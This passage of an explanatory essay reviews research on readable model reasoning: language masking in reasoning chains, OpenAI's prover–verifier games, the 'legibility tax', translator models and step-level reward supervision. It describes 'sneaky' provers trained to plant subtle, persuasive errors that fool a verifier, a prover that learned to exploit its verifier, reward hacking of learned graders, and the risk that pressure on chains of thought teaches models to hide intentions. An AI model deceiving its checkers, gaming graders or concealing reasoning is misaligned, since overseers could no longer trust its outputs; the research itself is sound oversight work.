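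The larger gain, 2.92 points on Gaokao, is less certain because each test set had only about 24 problems, so the gain amounts to less than one extra correct answer per test. The standard deviation across the five divisions was 2.12 points. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's individual decisions, adding a point for each helpful intervention and subtracting one for each harmful one. On the Gaokao test problems, the average was 0.00014 per decision, with a standard deviation of 0.0040, so the probe was barely better than making no interventions. A comparison with random interventions would show how much of the gain came from the probe's predictions.

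The MATH500 result is somewhat stronger, with about 100 test problems per division and a clearly positive decision score. On AIME 2024, a probe trained on Gaokao problems added one correct answer, and a probe trained on MATH500 added none. Li and colleagues have one good argument that the probe does more than pick the stronger language. On Gaokao Cloze, where Chinese was stronger, two-thirds of its interventions favoured English.

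### Restricting the script

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, masked whole writing systems instead of languages. Tokens in different scripts don't overlap, so this is easier to do cleanly. They applied the mask only to the reasoning and let the model write its final answer freely. The tests used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models were three that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. These are their average scores:

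| Language of the puzzle | No mask | Own script only | Latin only | Chinese characters only | Latin and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |

For English and Chinese puzzles, keeping the reasoning in the puzzle's own script lowered the average by only one point. The French result is weaker evidence about reasoning in French, because the Latin-only mask also allows English.

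For Hindi, restricting the models to Hindi's script lowered the score by 30 points, but restricting them to the Latin script raised it by 24. Both restrictions removed mixed scripts, so a single figure for the capability lost to readable reasoning could be very misleading. The models apparently reasoned far better in English than in Hindi, but didn't make full use of English unless forced to.

The last column shows whether mixing itself helps, by comparing models allowed to use both Latin and Chinese characters with models restricted to the better of the two. On average, mixing brought no improvement in five of the six languages and a one-point gain in Chinese. The main evidence for mixing comes from Arabic. When Wang and colleagues allowed Arabic and Chinese characters together, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81%, compared with 49% in Latin script alone. The other two models did worse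 with this combination than with the best single script.

### Asking the model to think in the user's language

A gentler method than masking is to write the beginning of the model's reasoning in the chosen language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, inserted a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in [language]." The model could still switch languages afterwards, but it usually continued in the chosen one.

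They tested six models in 11 languages on AIME, GPQA and the grade-school mathematics problems of MGSM. In the standard condition, the prompt simply instructed the model to think in a particular language. The table shows average accuracy with the instruction alone and then with the inserted sentence:

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 4.8% → 2.7% | 10.5% → 6.9% | 28.6% → 21.8% |
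| R1-Distill, 7 billion | 17.4% → 8.3% | 25.5% → 19.2% | 50.5% → 48.9% |
| R1-Distill, 14 billion | 27.2% → 14.4% | 40.5% → 29.1% | 68.1% → 63.9% |
| R1-Distill, 32 billion | 25.5% → 17.0% | 40.3% → 33.4% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 31.2% → 17.2% | 26.6% → 23.4% | 57.3% → 51.7% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32 billion | 44.8% → 29.6% | 53.6% → 39.8% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

The losses were largest on the hard problems. On AIME, the two 32-billion-parameter models lost about a third of their accuracy and the smaller models lost about half. Qi and colleagues say that the loss shrinks as models grow, but on AIME this is true only of the loss as a proportion of the original score. The larger Skywork model lost the most percentage points, 15.2.

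These averages include English and Chinese, so the loss in some of the other languages was probably larger. The models had often failed to follow the plain instruction. When told to think in French about French AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model thought in English 97% of the time. The inserted sentence mostly made models switch away from English or Chinese. Reasoning in English gave the highest accuracy even when the question was in another language.

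*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with eight models and multiple-choice questions on general knowledge in 15 languages. In Yoruba, the inserted sentence lowered the models' average score from 31% to about 22%. Two small models fell below 10%. Guessing among four options would earn 25%, so these two must often have failed to give a usable answer.

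But the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, improved. Its published scores average 68.6% across the 15 languages with the instruction and 71.3% with the inserted sentence. The model had seldom reasoned in the requested language with the instruction alone, so the gain can't be explained by its already doing so. Multiple-choice knowledge questions may need less reasoning than AIME problems, in which case forcing the language would do less harm.

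### Three causes of the losses

Forcing a trained model to reason in one language can lower its score for at least three reasons. The model may know that language less well and so reason less well in it. The restriction may also make the model produce text that it never learned to continue. Finally, mixing languages may itself help the model reason, and the restriction would remove that benefit. Only this last loss comes from requiring readability as such, and a bilingual reader might have been able to follow the mixed text anyway.

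Weakness in the required language probably explains most of the large losses. This fits the drop in Hindi, the much smaller losses in English and Chinese, and the finding by Qi and colleagues that English reasoning works best whatever the language of the question. Wang and colleagues also converted the activity in each layer into the most likely token while the models worked on Hindi puzzles, and found mostly Latin script until the final layers. The models may therefore have been working in something closer to English before they wrote anything.

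The English results better indicate how much the inserted sentence itself lowers scores, because the models would have reasoned in English anyway. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, inserting the English sentence changed the eight models' scores by between −7 and +2 points, with an average loss of 1.75. The three largest models gained an average of one point. A single unfamiliar sentence thus seems to disturb small models more than large ones.

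A mask can be more disruptive because it acts throughout the reasoning. When the mask allowed only Chinese characters, the 32-billion-parameter model in the script experiment solved 67% of the Chinese puzzles but 46% of the English ones. The model had to reason in Chinese both times, so weakness in Chinese can't explain the gap. Reasoning in Chinese about an English question was evidently unfamiliar. But the effect varied across the three models, and the smallest did slightly better on the English puzzles.

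Disruption may have contributed to the 5.6-point loss in QwQ-32B-Preview too. For instance, the mask blocked its usual English "Final Answer" heading, so the model had to end its answer another way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that hard masking may lower performance by itself.

A mask that intervenes less often should cause less disruption. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a small network to predict which groups of languages are appropriate at each point and block only the others. They tested it with three reasoning models on programming problems in Arabic and Hebrew. First-attempt accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.1 points for two of the models and rose by 0.3 for the third. Stray Chinese or Japanese characters had appeared in at most 1.5% of the responses, so this experiment, like the QwQ result on English problems, mainly shows that enforcing a language rule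 has little effect on accuracy when the model rarely breaks it.

The evidence that language mixing itself helps is weaker. The probe's gains of 1.6 to 2.9 points are the most direct support, but they are uncertain, and the script experiment mostly found no advantage in having two scripts available. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analyzed about 7,000 reasoning chains from 17 models, adjusting for model, language and question difficulty. More frequent switching had no significant association with accuracy. Irregular bursts of switching were associated with more wrong answers, and switches that used the right word for the meaning were associated with more correct ones.

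This pattern would appear if mixing were harmless and confused models switched erratically, or if some switches helped and others hurt. In a larger set of more than 80,000 chains, including some from models that Lin and Jurgens had trained further, dense switching correlated with wrong answers and a more even balance of languages correlated with right ones, but these correlations don't establish cause either.

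### What retraining would change

Training under the restriction should remove most of the disruption, because the model practises continuing text in the required language. It should also reduce, but probably not eliminate, the model's weakness in that language. If mixing languages is useful in itself, the loss from preventing it would remain unless the model learned to express the same ideas equally well in one language.

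A small amount of training doesn't prevent the loss of accuracy. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 100 translated solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in the intended language almost every time for Thai and Telugu and about 80% of the time for Japanese, but its accuracy still fell. Increasing the number of solutions to 250 recovered little of the loss.

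*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) used far more training, giving nine models of up to 8 billion parameters 500 steps of reinforcement learning on automatically generated reasoning problems. Correct answers earned a bonus if the model reasoned in English in some runs, or in the language of the question in others. When each model trained on questions in a single language, those rewarded for English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. When models trained on all 11 languages at once, the average gap was 6.6 points.

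These gaps are mostly much smaller than the AIME losses from the inserted sentence, as expected if training removes the disruption and strengthens the model's command of the language. But the tests differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Dobler and colleagues also left out some of the hardest cases, because they rewarded a language other than English only if the model already used it in at least 2.5% of its chains, and compared only runs in which both rewards had controlled the language. Even so, one small model scored more than 10 points higher on easy mathematics problems in Spanish, Thai and Swahili when it reasoned in English.

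In *ReasonXL*, Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026) first retrained models to imitate a large collection of translated reasoning chains, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and language. A 3-billion-parameter model's average on German mathematics and science tests fell from 61.6% to 50.9% after imitation and returned to 61.6% after reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model's average in Spanish fell from 69.2% to 42.0%, then rose only to 48.4%.

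Gurgurov and colleagues compared the retrained model only with the original, so the German recovery doesn't rule out a capability loss from the language requirement. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, likewise trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason in Japanese and found that it at best matched strong models that reason in English.

For English readers, the required language is usually the one the model already reasons best in, so weakness in that language no longer lowers the score. Training can remove most of the disruption, which leaves only the loss of whatever mixing languages contributes. The masking experiments don't measure that loss for a model that mixes heavily on English questions, because the models tested in English hardly mixed. The small model that Li and colleagues followed through outcome training did mix heavily on English questions by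 the end, but they didn't test it with a mask.

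## Prover–verifier training and the legibility tax

A program can enforce a language rule without understanding the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model can check, which is closer to what step supervision needs. Their model solved about 60% of a set of grade-school math problems, while the same starting model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. That 20-point gap is far larger than the slight loss DeepSeek found with its language reward, although part of the gap may come from the training method.

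### Helpful and sneaky provers

The method is a game between the prover, a strong model that writes solutions, and the verifier, a weak model that scores how likely each answer is to be right. The prompt gives the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. Training rewards solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, in an explanation that is otherwise as detailed and coherent as possible.

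Without the sneaky role, the verifier would learn only from mistakes that the prover makes by accident. Kirchner and colleagues wanted it to withstand deliberate deception too, so they define a checkable prover by two conditions. Here v(x, z) is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x:

completeness: for every problem x, the helpful solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1

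soundness: for every problem x and every prover s of the same kind, if s(x) is wrong, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

A verifier that accepts every solution fails soundness if a prover writes a wrong one, while rejecting every solution is sound but fails completeness. Completeness also requires the helpful prover to solve every problem, so a model that made a single mistake would not count as checkable, even if its work were clear.

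In an idealised version of the game, the verifier commits to a scoring rule, and the provers then find the best solutions they can for their roles. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both conditions hold at equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Conversely, any verifier and helpful prover that meet both conditions are part of an equilibrium. The order matters because a verifier that commits first has to withstand the best possible attack on its rule.

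The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real language models are more limited, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. In practice, the researchers settled for a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts the prover's correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks.

### One round of training

Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and had been lightly trained on mathematics, including human-written derivations. In the main runs, the verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The prover and verifier trained on separate halves of a dataset that combined GSM8K with 100,000 similar problems generated by ChatGPT.

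Each round begins with the verifier. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem to give the correct one a higher score. The training objective converts the difference between the two scores into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of correct solution − score of wrong solution))

A lead of 1 for the correct solution gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training raises this probability, while a small penalty keeps the scores centred near zero. The labels show only whether the final answers are right, so the verifier must learn from them what separates a sound solution from a flawed one.

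The prover then trains against the finished verifier by reinforcement learning. It writes a batch of solutions for each problem and role, and the program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. If the difference is zero or negative, the reward is −1. If it is positive, the reward is the difference when the solution's correctness matches the role, and the negative of the difference when it doesn't.

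Suppose a batch has four solutions, with an average verifier score of 1.0. The last column shows an alternative rule that Kirchner and colleagues also tried, which pays the verifier's score for a correct solution and −2 for a wrong one:

| Solution | Verifier score | Lead over average | Reward, helpful role | Reward, sneaky role | Alternative rule, helpful role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +3.0 |
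| Wrong but persuasive | 2.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 |
| Correct but obscure | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong and unpersuasive | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Under the main rule, a helpful prover gets no more reward for a correct solution that is hard to follow than for a wrong one that is unpersuasive. The rule prioritizes persuading the verifier over getting the answer right and could easily discourage some correct solutions.

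The verifier did not become steadily harder to fool under the alternative rule, even though that rule always gives a correct solution the higher reward and so looks safer for accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which would let a verifier tell right solutions from wrong ones by style without learning anything about the mathematics. Under the main rule, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but only about as well as chance in the last. Under the alternative rule, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout.

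At the start of the next round, both models return to their initial weights. Only the verifier's training data changes. It now also contains solutions from the latest provers, including those that fooled the previous verifier.

The tricks therefore have to become subtler. One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), includes two sneaky answers to this problem. The first-round answer correctly makes Shawna 9 but then multiplies 5 by 9 to get 36. The third-round answer multiplies correctly but uses the wrong age for Shawna, making her 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75.

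The researchers also had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst portion of each solution still rated very low, which suggests that the flaws became fewer and more localised. A grader has to find one bad line among several good ones to catch such a solution.

### Judging a solution in 45 seconds

The comparison model was rewarded only for correct final answers and had no verifier. Its solutions grew longer as it began solving each question in several ways. They later became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. At about 8,000 training steps, its accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

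Kirchner and colleagues measured the effect on human readers by asking 75 contractors to judge solutions as correct or incorrect. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw solutions from the starting model, from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution per model and problem, so guessing would score about 50%. They capped each contractor's work at four hours, did not tell them which judgments were right, and excluded four who did no better than chance. The experiment produced 15,983 judgments.

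Contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions but were slower and less accurate with the correctness-only model's. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

Harder test problems may explain some of this increase. Contractors' accuracy fell most on questions that the correctness-only model could not reliably solve. The test also excluded problems for which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. As a model improves, fewer easy problems produce any wrong solutions, so the problems left in the test are likely to be harder for people as well. This can't be the whole explanation, because the helpful prover also improved and its solutions did not become harder to judge.

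The test also has a time limit, so it measures how quickly someone can check a solution, which is only part of what step supervision requires. A solution that works a problem three ways takes longer to read even if every line is clear, but a step grader with no time limit might still grade it well.

The test also gives readers no credit for noticing bad reasoning behind a right answer, because a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. The researchers told contractors to judge the whole solution and to be lenient about language, so some of the contractors' extra errors on the correctness-only model's solutions could be valid objections to unsound steps.

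### About half of the gain

Over successive rounds of the game, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions as accurately as they had judged the starting model's. The prover also solved far more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax and credit the idea to Jan Leike, a co-author. Leike's 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines a performance tax as any capability a model loses compared with an unaligned model. He separates this from the development tax, which covers labour, data and computing, and from the delay before a company can release the model. The legibility tax is a performance tax on grade-school mathematics. The game also has a development tax because each round requires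 training another verifier and prover.

The broader term "alignment tax" is older than Leike's essay. The post *pop culture alignment research and taxes* attributes the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the term's popularity to Paul Christiano, both AI alignment researchers.

The original paper plots its accuracies without stating the final figures in words. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put them at 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training. They don't give the starting accuracy, but OpenAI reports that the game achieved half of the improvement from correctness-only training. The start can be inferred from these figures:

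(60 − start) / (80 − start) = 1/2, so start = 40%

Correctness-only training therefore gained about 40 points and the game about 20, a loss of about 50% of the gain. The starting point is inferred and only approximate. If "half" means anywhere from 45% to 55%, the starting accuracy was between about 36% and 44%.

### How much of the loss comes from the game

The two training methods differed in more than the legibility of the solutions. In the prover–verifier game, one model served as both the helpful and the sneaky prover. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think the shared weights may be the reason. Teaching a model to make convincing mistakes could plausibly make it worse at avoiding them. If so, the loss would come from the game rather than from legibility, and a developer who made solutions readable another way might avoid it.

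The reward rule is another possible cause, since it could penalise correct solutions for being less persuasive than average. Some of the 20 points could also reflect the prover having less practice at solving problems. The correctness-only model trained for up to 8,000 steps in one run, while the prover in the main version of the game restarted every round and stopped once its sneaky solutions had become as convincing as its helpful ones.

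Kirchner and colleagues give a more basic reason why their estimate may be too pessimistic. The prover had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text, so every line of its work affected its verifier score. It could not try ideas on rough paper first and write up only the successful argument, as a person can. The researchers suggest letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification.

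The comparison also depends on the choice of baseline. The researchers could have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were easier to follow. Such a model might have come closer to the game's combination of accuracy and legibility. They didn't try this because they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop.

The estimate could also be too low for harder work. The experiment used only grade-school problems, which have short, fairly standard solutions, so a model can write them clearly without giving up unusual methods. Satisfying a weak reader might reduce accuracy more on problems where the best solution is long or unfamiliar. The researchers also expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are hard to obtain.

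A user might recover some of the lost accuracy by asking the prover for several solutions and keeping the one the trained verifier scores highest. Kirchner and colleagues tested this with sets of solutions, half of them correct, and found that later verifiers made better choices from later provers' solutions. But they left out problems that lacked enough correct or incorrect solutions to fill a set, so the test can't determine how many attempts the legible prover would need to reach 80%. Leike's preferred measure, the extra computation needed to make up the loss, requires that number.

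### The size of the verifier

The game worked in much the same way when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/63 of the prover's pretraining compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with several sentences about introducing "useful notations", multiplied 3 by 5 to get 190, turned the ages into dollars and gave 385 as the answer.

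Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A very weak verifier, by contrast, may be unable to follow the mathematics. They acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could have caused both failures.

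Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were more robust. The researchers attacked them with separate provers trained only to deceive. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. A verifier with 1/1,000 remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round.

These results make it doubtful that readable reasoning carries a fixed loss of 20 points, because the outcome depended on who had to read it. They also suggest that human grading will become harder, since people don't improve as fast as models do and a human reader is therefore like a verifier that shrinks each year relative to the prover. If the failure at 1/10,000 reflects a real limit, readers far weaker than the model might not be able to train it to write clear solutions.

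The sneaky prover may also help train human or automated graders, since it produces realistic mistakes that researchers already know are there. Contractors became worse at judging its solutions over the rounds, although they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. The pilot had only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

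The same pilot included solutions from a prover rewarded only for raising the verifier's score, not for correctness. The prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and each round ended when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Repeated rounds made the verifier harder to exploit, but contractors did not become significantly better at judging the prover's solutions. Training a prover to score well with a weak verifier may therefore not be enough to produce text that people can check, though the pilot is too flawed to be conclusive.

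### A solver and a separate translator

Kim and Lee object to the definition of completeness that requires every solution to be correct, because a model can fail to solve some problems and still give proofs that a reader can check on the rest. Their definition requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. They leave the definition of soundness essentially the same.

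This lets them divide the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had proposed. They first train a solver on outcome rewards alone, then freeze it. A translator reads the problem and rewrites the solver's solution so that a weak verifier can check it. The rewritten solution must end with the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A sneaky translator, which also receives the correct answer, writes a persuasive case for a wrong one.

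As in the original game, the verifier and the translators train in alternating rounds. The ordinary translator receives a reward of −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its text is no more convincing than the average for that problem. Otherwise, the reward is the amount by which the text's score for convincingness exceeds the average, counted as positive if the solver was right and negative if it was wrong. The translator therefore has an incentive to make correct solutions convincing, but no incentive to do the same for incorrect ones.

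Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They also trained an ordinary prover–verifier game with the same models and tested everything on 1,024 grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy | Gain over base | Share of gain forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% | | |
| Solver, outcome rewards only | 57.0% | 47.4 points | None |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% | 47.3 points | 0.2% |
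| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% | 12.7 points | 73% |

The translator's loss of 0.1 points is a difference of one test problem. The ordinary game scored 34.7 points below the solver, a difference far too large to be explained by the choice of test problems.

The translator's accuracy is less impressive than it looks in the table. Its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with that answer, so it only has to copy. On the test problems, its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, but almost any competent rewriting would also preserve the answers. Whether the translations are easier to check is a harder question.

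The loss in the ordinary game is also hard to interpret. Kim and Lee's version lost 73% of the gain, compared with about half in the original, but they had changed several parts of the method to speed it up. For example, they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and rescaled the verifier's scores differently. They also stopped this game at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one, but trained the translator for eight rounds.

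Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by training compute, so the ratios are not strictly comparable, but they reported no results for the main game with verifiers between 1/63 of the prover's size and equal size. The one-fifth-size verifier may have been too similar to the prover for the ordinary game to work well. Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier a third as large as the prover and saw only limited improvement in legibility.

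The ordinary prover also had no scratch space, so the verifier saw everything it wrote while solving the problem. The translator could draw on a solution of up to 2,048 tokens that the verifier never saw, and then write up to 2,048 more. Kim and Lee recognise that this difference could be another main cause of the tax. The natural comparison would be with an ordinary prover that could reason privately before writing its proof, which they list as future work.

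Translation also takes computation. If the translation is about as long as the solution, it roughly doubles the text the system has to write, an overhead of about 100% under Leike's measure. A developer could reduce this by translating only the answers that someone wants to check. Translating one answer in ten would add about 10%. If a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens and needs only a page to justify its answer, translating every answer might still add little.

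The solver, a Llama 2 model from 2023, still failed 43% of grade-school problems after training. Its reasoning was already fairly easy to read. The published example from the trained solver is an ordinary step-by-step solution in English, with no garbled or mixed-language text for the translator to decode. The experiment doesn't establish that a translator could make sense of reasoning that only a stronger model can follow.

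### What the translations contain

Kim and Lee did not test human readers, but they report that the translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds, and they publish samples. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added 42 and answered 168.

The untrained translator's version is wordy but includes every step. After eight rounds, the translation is much shorter. It gives yesterday's 42 books, calculates today's 126 and then states "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round contains the same two calculations but ends with 126. Apart from small differences in wording, only the last line distinguishes the right solution from the wrong one.

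A single sample can't show how often this happens, and most adults would supply the missing addition without noticing. But the prompt required the translator to explain every step and make no logical leaps, and the translator followed that instruction less well after training than before. The verifier evidently didn't need the addition, or the reward would have discouraged leaving it out. As Roytburg and colleagues observe, reasoning can be coherent from one line to the next and still skip a critical part that only a strong model can fill in. On a harder problem, the skipped step might be the one that needed checking.

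A more demanding test would hide the final answer from the reader. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a verifier model receives the question and the reasoning and has to predict the answer. This would expose translations that only state the right number. It might not catch the library example, because a verifier that can add 126 and 42 would supply the missing step itself.

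Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. Faithfulness usually means that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, which is a much stronger requirement. Suppose the solver simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6s, and the translator writes that dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. The translation is sound, easy to check and faithful by their definition, but it describes a method the solver never used. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but its reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score.

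The translation would be more useful if the solver applied the same trick to 15/54. Striking out the 5s gives 1/4 again, this time incorrectly, and the translator would have to justify that answer. A good verifier should reject the attempt, because no valid argument leads to 1/4. Translation could therefore help people decide which answers to trust, even if it shows them little about how the solver works.

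The method avoids the tax because the solver finishes training before the translator begins, so the solver never has to give up a method that a weak reader can't follow. For the same reason, grading the steps of the translation would train the translator to write better proofs, but the solver would go on cancelling digits. To discourage that habit, a developer would have to train the solver on grades of its own steps, and it might then lose some of the accuracy that the separate translator preserves.

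DeepSeek made a similar division when it had R1's helpfulness model score only the final summary. Kirchner and colleagues warn that any training pressure on a chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions as well as lower its accuracy. A developer who accepts that argument would leave the solver's chain untidy, keep it as evidence of what the model is doing, and use the translation to check the answer.

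## Experiments that reward individual reasoning steps

None of the readability experiments so far trained a model on grades for its individual steps. They measured a possible capability loss from step supervision but not its main benefit, which is that a model can learn more from grades on 40 steps than from one grade on the final answer. Researchers have been comparing step and outcome supervision directly since 2022. In most of their results, accuracy held steady or rose when step grades were added to answer checks, although training on step grades alone has often gone wrong.

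### Grade-school mathematics in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K math word problems. In their purest form of outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. In the simplest form of process supervision, they trained the model to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave the most common answer.

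The two models were almost equally accurate, with the outcome-trained one getting 23.5% of final answers wrong and the imitator 22.3%. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's right answers came with at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the imitator. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly worked out that he uses 6 masks a day and doubled that to get the right answer for two days, but in between it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

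Imitating good steps is different from having one's own steps graded, so the researchers also trained two reward models. One learned from final answers to predict whether a partial solution would end correctly. The other, a process reward model, learned from human judgments of whether the steps so far were right. They used these models to choose among the 96 solutions at test time, and in some runs to train the solver too:

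| Training of the solver | Model choosing the solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then right answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
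| Imitation, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The last three rows are the fairest test of step rewards because all three solvers started from the same imitation-trained model. In the process-supervised run, the solver generated 96 candidates for each step, continued from the highest-graded one, and then trained on the finished solutions. Its error rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than that of the solver trained on right answers. This difference is about one standard error on a test of 1,319 problems, so the step grades did no visible harm and may have helped a little.

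The outcome reward model did just as well, apparently because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

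### Choosing among finished solutions

OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more human labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected 800,000 judgments of individual steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset. They mostly showed annotators solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current grader, because the grader must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each.

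A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a reward model picked one. The step-trained reward model multiplied its estimates that each step was correct. Four steps rated at 95% each would give a solution a score of 0.81, but if it rated one of them at 30%, the score would drop to 0.26. These are the shares of problems for which each method picked a right answer:

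| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

The process reward model's lead of 5.8 points amounts to 29 problems. The model also led by 9.1 points on recent science and mathematics exams. The outcome reward model was trained on many more solutions, but those used for the process reward model were more carefully chosen. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed, using their large step grader in place of human annotators. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They identify where the mistake in a bad solution is, while outcome labels only indicate that there is one.

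Lightman and colleagues concluded that step supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. This conclusion applies to training reward models. They deliberately did not train the solver by reinforcement learning, so it wrote the same solutions whichever reward model chose among them. The solver never had to give up a method that the reward model couldn't follow, and it couldn't learn what the reward model would wrongly accept. Their 5.8-point gain is good evidence that step labels contain useful information, but little evidence of what happens when a model is trained against them.

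### Why DeepSeek gave up on process reward models

DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives three reasons for stopping, in the "Unsuccessful Attempts" section of its Nature supplement.

DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. This is easy in a school solution with one calculation per line, but a long chain may contain a failed attempt that the model later abandons. The abandoned passage contains false statements, yet writing it may have been the right thing to do. DeepSeek also found it hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labelling may be unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, it considered reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) inevitable once a learned model does the grading. Retraining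 the grader to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

DeepSeek agrees with Lightman and colleagues that process reward models rank finished solutions well, and adds that they can guide a search. But it judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning to be small relative to the extra computation. It published no scores from these attempts, and it cautions that its failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

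DeepSeek's problem was with the grader, and it would have been just as serious if the model's reasoning had already been perfectly clear. DeepSeek does not list a loss of capability from readable steps among its reasons.

### Adding step rewards to RLVR

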